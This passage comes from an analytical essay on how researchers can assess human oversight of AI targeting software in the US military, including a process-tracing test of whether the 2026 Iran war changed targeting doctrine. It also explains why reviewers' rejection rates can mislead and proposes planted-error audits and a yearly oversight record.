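Memory is harder to correct for. Kraus writes that in 2022 a pointed sceptic of Maven took over the agency that had absorbed much of its work, and that within a few years he was fully convinced. Someone interviewed after changing their mind may play down their old doubts, or exaggerate them to make a better story. Interviews in both 2022 and 2026 would have recorded his doubts while he still held them. The book is strong evidence of who did what and in what order, but much weaker evidence of how the amount of checking changed, because measuring that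 requires review times and rejection rates from several years.

### Why researchers know most about systems that failed

Bode told Ruigrok that major failures of air defence systems often led to greater openness, with more people speaking up and more reports on how the systems worked. This helps researchers, but it also gives them an unrepresentative set of cases.

Suppose 20 headquarters use similar targeting software, and 15 of them review each target in under a minute. Three headquarters make notorious mistakes, and inquiries find that all three reviewed targets in under a minute. This is weak evidence that hasty reviews caused the mistakes, because three headquarters picked at random from the 20 would all be hasty about 40 per cent of the time. To learn whether haste contributed, researchers would also have to examine headquarters that made no such mistakes, but their records stay closed.

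Publicity creates the opposite bias, because armed forces and companies invite journalists to successful demonstrations. Outsiders therefore hear about the fastest exercises and the worst strikes but seldom about ordinary shifts. Researchers can reduce both biases by choosing cases before they know the outcomes, and by using routine records such as training schedules, contracts and audits. Reports of near misses also help, because they show errors that checks caught.

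Even after a failure, the facts come out gradually. A researcher who relied only on early accounts of the Minab school strike, such as the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, would have recorded a human error involving outdated coordinates and no role for Maven.

### Did the war with Iran change American targeting doctrine?

The war began on 28 February 2026, and in April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine with a new chapter on AI. The timing suggests that the war caused the change. Researchers can test this with process tracing, which means examining a single case for the evidence each rival explanation would leave behind. In what political scientists call a hoop test, an explanation fails if evidence it requires is missing. A smoking gun is evidence so hard to explain any other way that finding it nearly settles the matter.

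There are at least three possible answers. The war may have caused the new chapter, had no effect on a revision already under way, or altered an existing draft.

| Evidence | The war caused the chapter | The revision ran its course | The war altered an existing draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the new edition | No plan from before the war includes the chapter | A plan from before the war includes it | A plan from before the war includes it |
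| Drafts | The chapter first appears after 28 February | A draft from before the war closely matches the final text | A draft from before the war differs on points that the war raised |
| Reviewers' comments in March and April | They ask for the chapter and cite Iran | They do not lead to changes because of Iran | Some cite Iran, and the wording changes |
| Other military publications | AI enters doctrine mainly after the war starts | AI enters other texts before the war as well | AI enters other texts before the war as well |

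The war can have caused the chapter only if staff had time to write and clear it after the war began, which makes the timing a hoop test. The approval came in April, 32 to 61 days after the war began, depending on the day. The Joint Chiefs' manual sets a nominal 300 days for a full revision, including 90 for drafting, and the shorter procedure for changing part of a publication takes 100 days. The claim narrowly passes because there is also a procedure for urgent changes, but staff would have had to write and clear a whole chapter unusually fast.

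A revision that took the standard 300 days and ended in April 2026 would have begun in June or early July 2025. That date is only a guide, because the 300-day timetable dates from November 2025, when the manual was signed. A revision started on the day of signing would have run until September 2026, so the work on the targeting doctrine probably began under the earlier procedure, or else it went faster than planned.

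The Joint Staff says the changes came from a "comprehensive, multi-year process", according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The spokesperson listed exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future among the sources of lessons, but did not mention Iran. If the statement is true, the war did not start the revision. But the Pentagon had a reason to present its doctrine as the result of long planning rather than a hurried response to a war in which it had just destroyed a school. This edition also came only 19 months after the previous one, so either the process began before the September 2024 edition came out or the term "multi-year" is loose.

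The November manual is better evidence because it was not written in response to questions about the war. Bloomberg describes the disputed passages as part of a new chapter on the future of targeting, and the Joint Chiefs had created a place for such chapters three and a half months before the first strike. That earlier decision could explain why the manual has a chapter on the future, but not why the chapter suggests that the force may need "completely autonomous systems".

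Air Force publications also suggest a wider round of revisions. The U.S. Air Force's *Recently Published Doctrine* lists a doctrine note on AI from April 2025, almost a year before the war. Its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces six revised publications, all approved on 1 May 2026. The one on countering weapons of mass destruction now covers AI, and the one on targeting adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. The targeting text also takes 50 revised definitions from the joint doctrine, but the newsletter doesn't specify whether they came from the 2024 edition or the April edition. If they came from the April edition, the Air Force must have been working from drafts, which would mean much of the joint text was settled earlier.

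The joint doctrine's stronger focus on civilian harm appeared within weeks of the announcement of the Minab investigation, which suggests it was a reaction. But Hegseth had cut most of the teams that worked on civilian harm, so the new passages could equally have come from staff work that had continued from an older policy.

The evidence makes it unlikely that the war started the revision. It doesn't show whether the war changed the wording or sped up the approval, and Bloomberg, which read the document, found it unclear whether the text reflected lessons from Iran. The conclusion also depends on whether planning counts as part of the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the opening strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, according to The Washington Times (2026). Officers could have drawn lessons from that planning and put them into a draft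 before the strikes began.

The military probably has the documents that would answer the question. Under the November manual, each revision starts with a program directive that includes a table of contents. Reviewers then comment on the draft, and staff record which comments they accepted. If a directive signed before the war lists the chapter, the war did not create it. A comment from March that cites Iran and asks for the sentence on autonomous systems would be very strong evidence that the war altered an existing draft. The manual requires staff to post directives and drafts on restricted websites, so outsiders can't check for either.

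### Why a falling rejection rate can mislead

Even with access to records, researchers can be misled if they judge oversight by how often reviewers reject recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 60 per cent are right. A perfect reviewer rejects the 400 wrong ones. If developers then improve the system until 90 per cent are right, the same reviewer, just as careful, rejects only 100.

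The number of rejections depends on the software's accuracy (a), the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch (c) and the share of right ones that they reject by mistake (f):

rejections per 1,000 = 1,000 × [(1 − a) × c + a × f]

The number of rejections alone gives one equation with three unknowns. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, which leaves two unknowns.

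| Software's accuracy | Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | Rejections per 1,000 | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 400 | 0 |
| 60% | 25% | 100 | 300 |
| 90% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

A reviewer who rejects 100 of every 1,000 recommendations could be catching every error made by good software, or missing three in four errors made by poor software. A headquarters could go from one situation to the other without any change in its monthly rejection figures.

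Reviewers can also become less careful while fewer errors reach the commander. If the software is 60 per cent accurate and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, 80 errors get through per 1,000 recommendations. If the software improves to 90 per cent accuracy and reviewers catch only half of its errors, 50 get through. But the total can rise if the headquarters processes more targets. At 5,000 recommendations a month, 250 errors would get through.

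Planting errors among the software's recommendations gives an estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 80 out of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80 per cent, give or take eight percentage points. If they also reject 80 out of 1,000 real recommendations, and few of those rejections are mistaken, the software made roughly 100 errors and about 20 got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

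A later audit can test that assumption by having a separate team, with more time and fresh information, recheck a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted. With 20 errors among 920 accepted recommendations, a sample of 300 would contain only six or seven errors, so the team would need large samples or many months of results to detect a change. It would also need to find out whether each recommendation was correct, which can be impossible once a strike has destroyed the building.

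### What a military could record each year

A military could collect the necessary figures without publishing them during a war, provided that it kept the definitions the same and let an auditor with a security clearance compare the years. People from outside the unit should plant the errors and choose the samples, because a unit that reports its own catch rate has a reason to make the test easy. A basic yearly record would include:

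- the number of recommendations per reviewer per shift, and how many reviewers rejected or amended, for each type of target and version of the model
- review times, including the fastest tenth as well as the median, and how often analysts consulted anything outside the program
- the share of planted errors that reviewers caught
- the errors that auditors found in random samples of accepted and rejected recommendations
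- reviewers' scores on a standard test with the software switched off
- reviewers' hours of training and months in post
- every waiver, exception and change to written procedure, with its date and the person who authorised it
- reports of civilian harm, the number that the command investigated, and the corrections that followed
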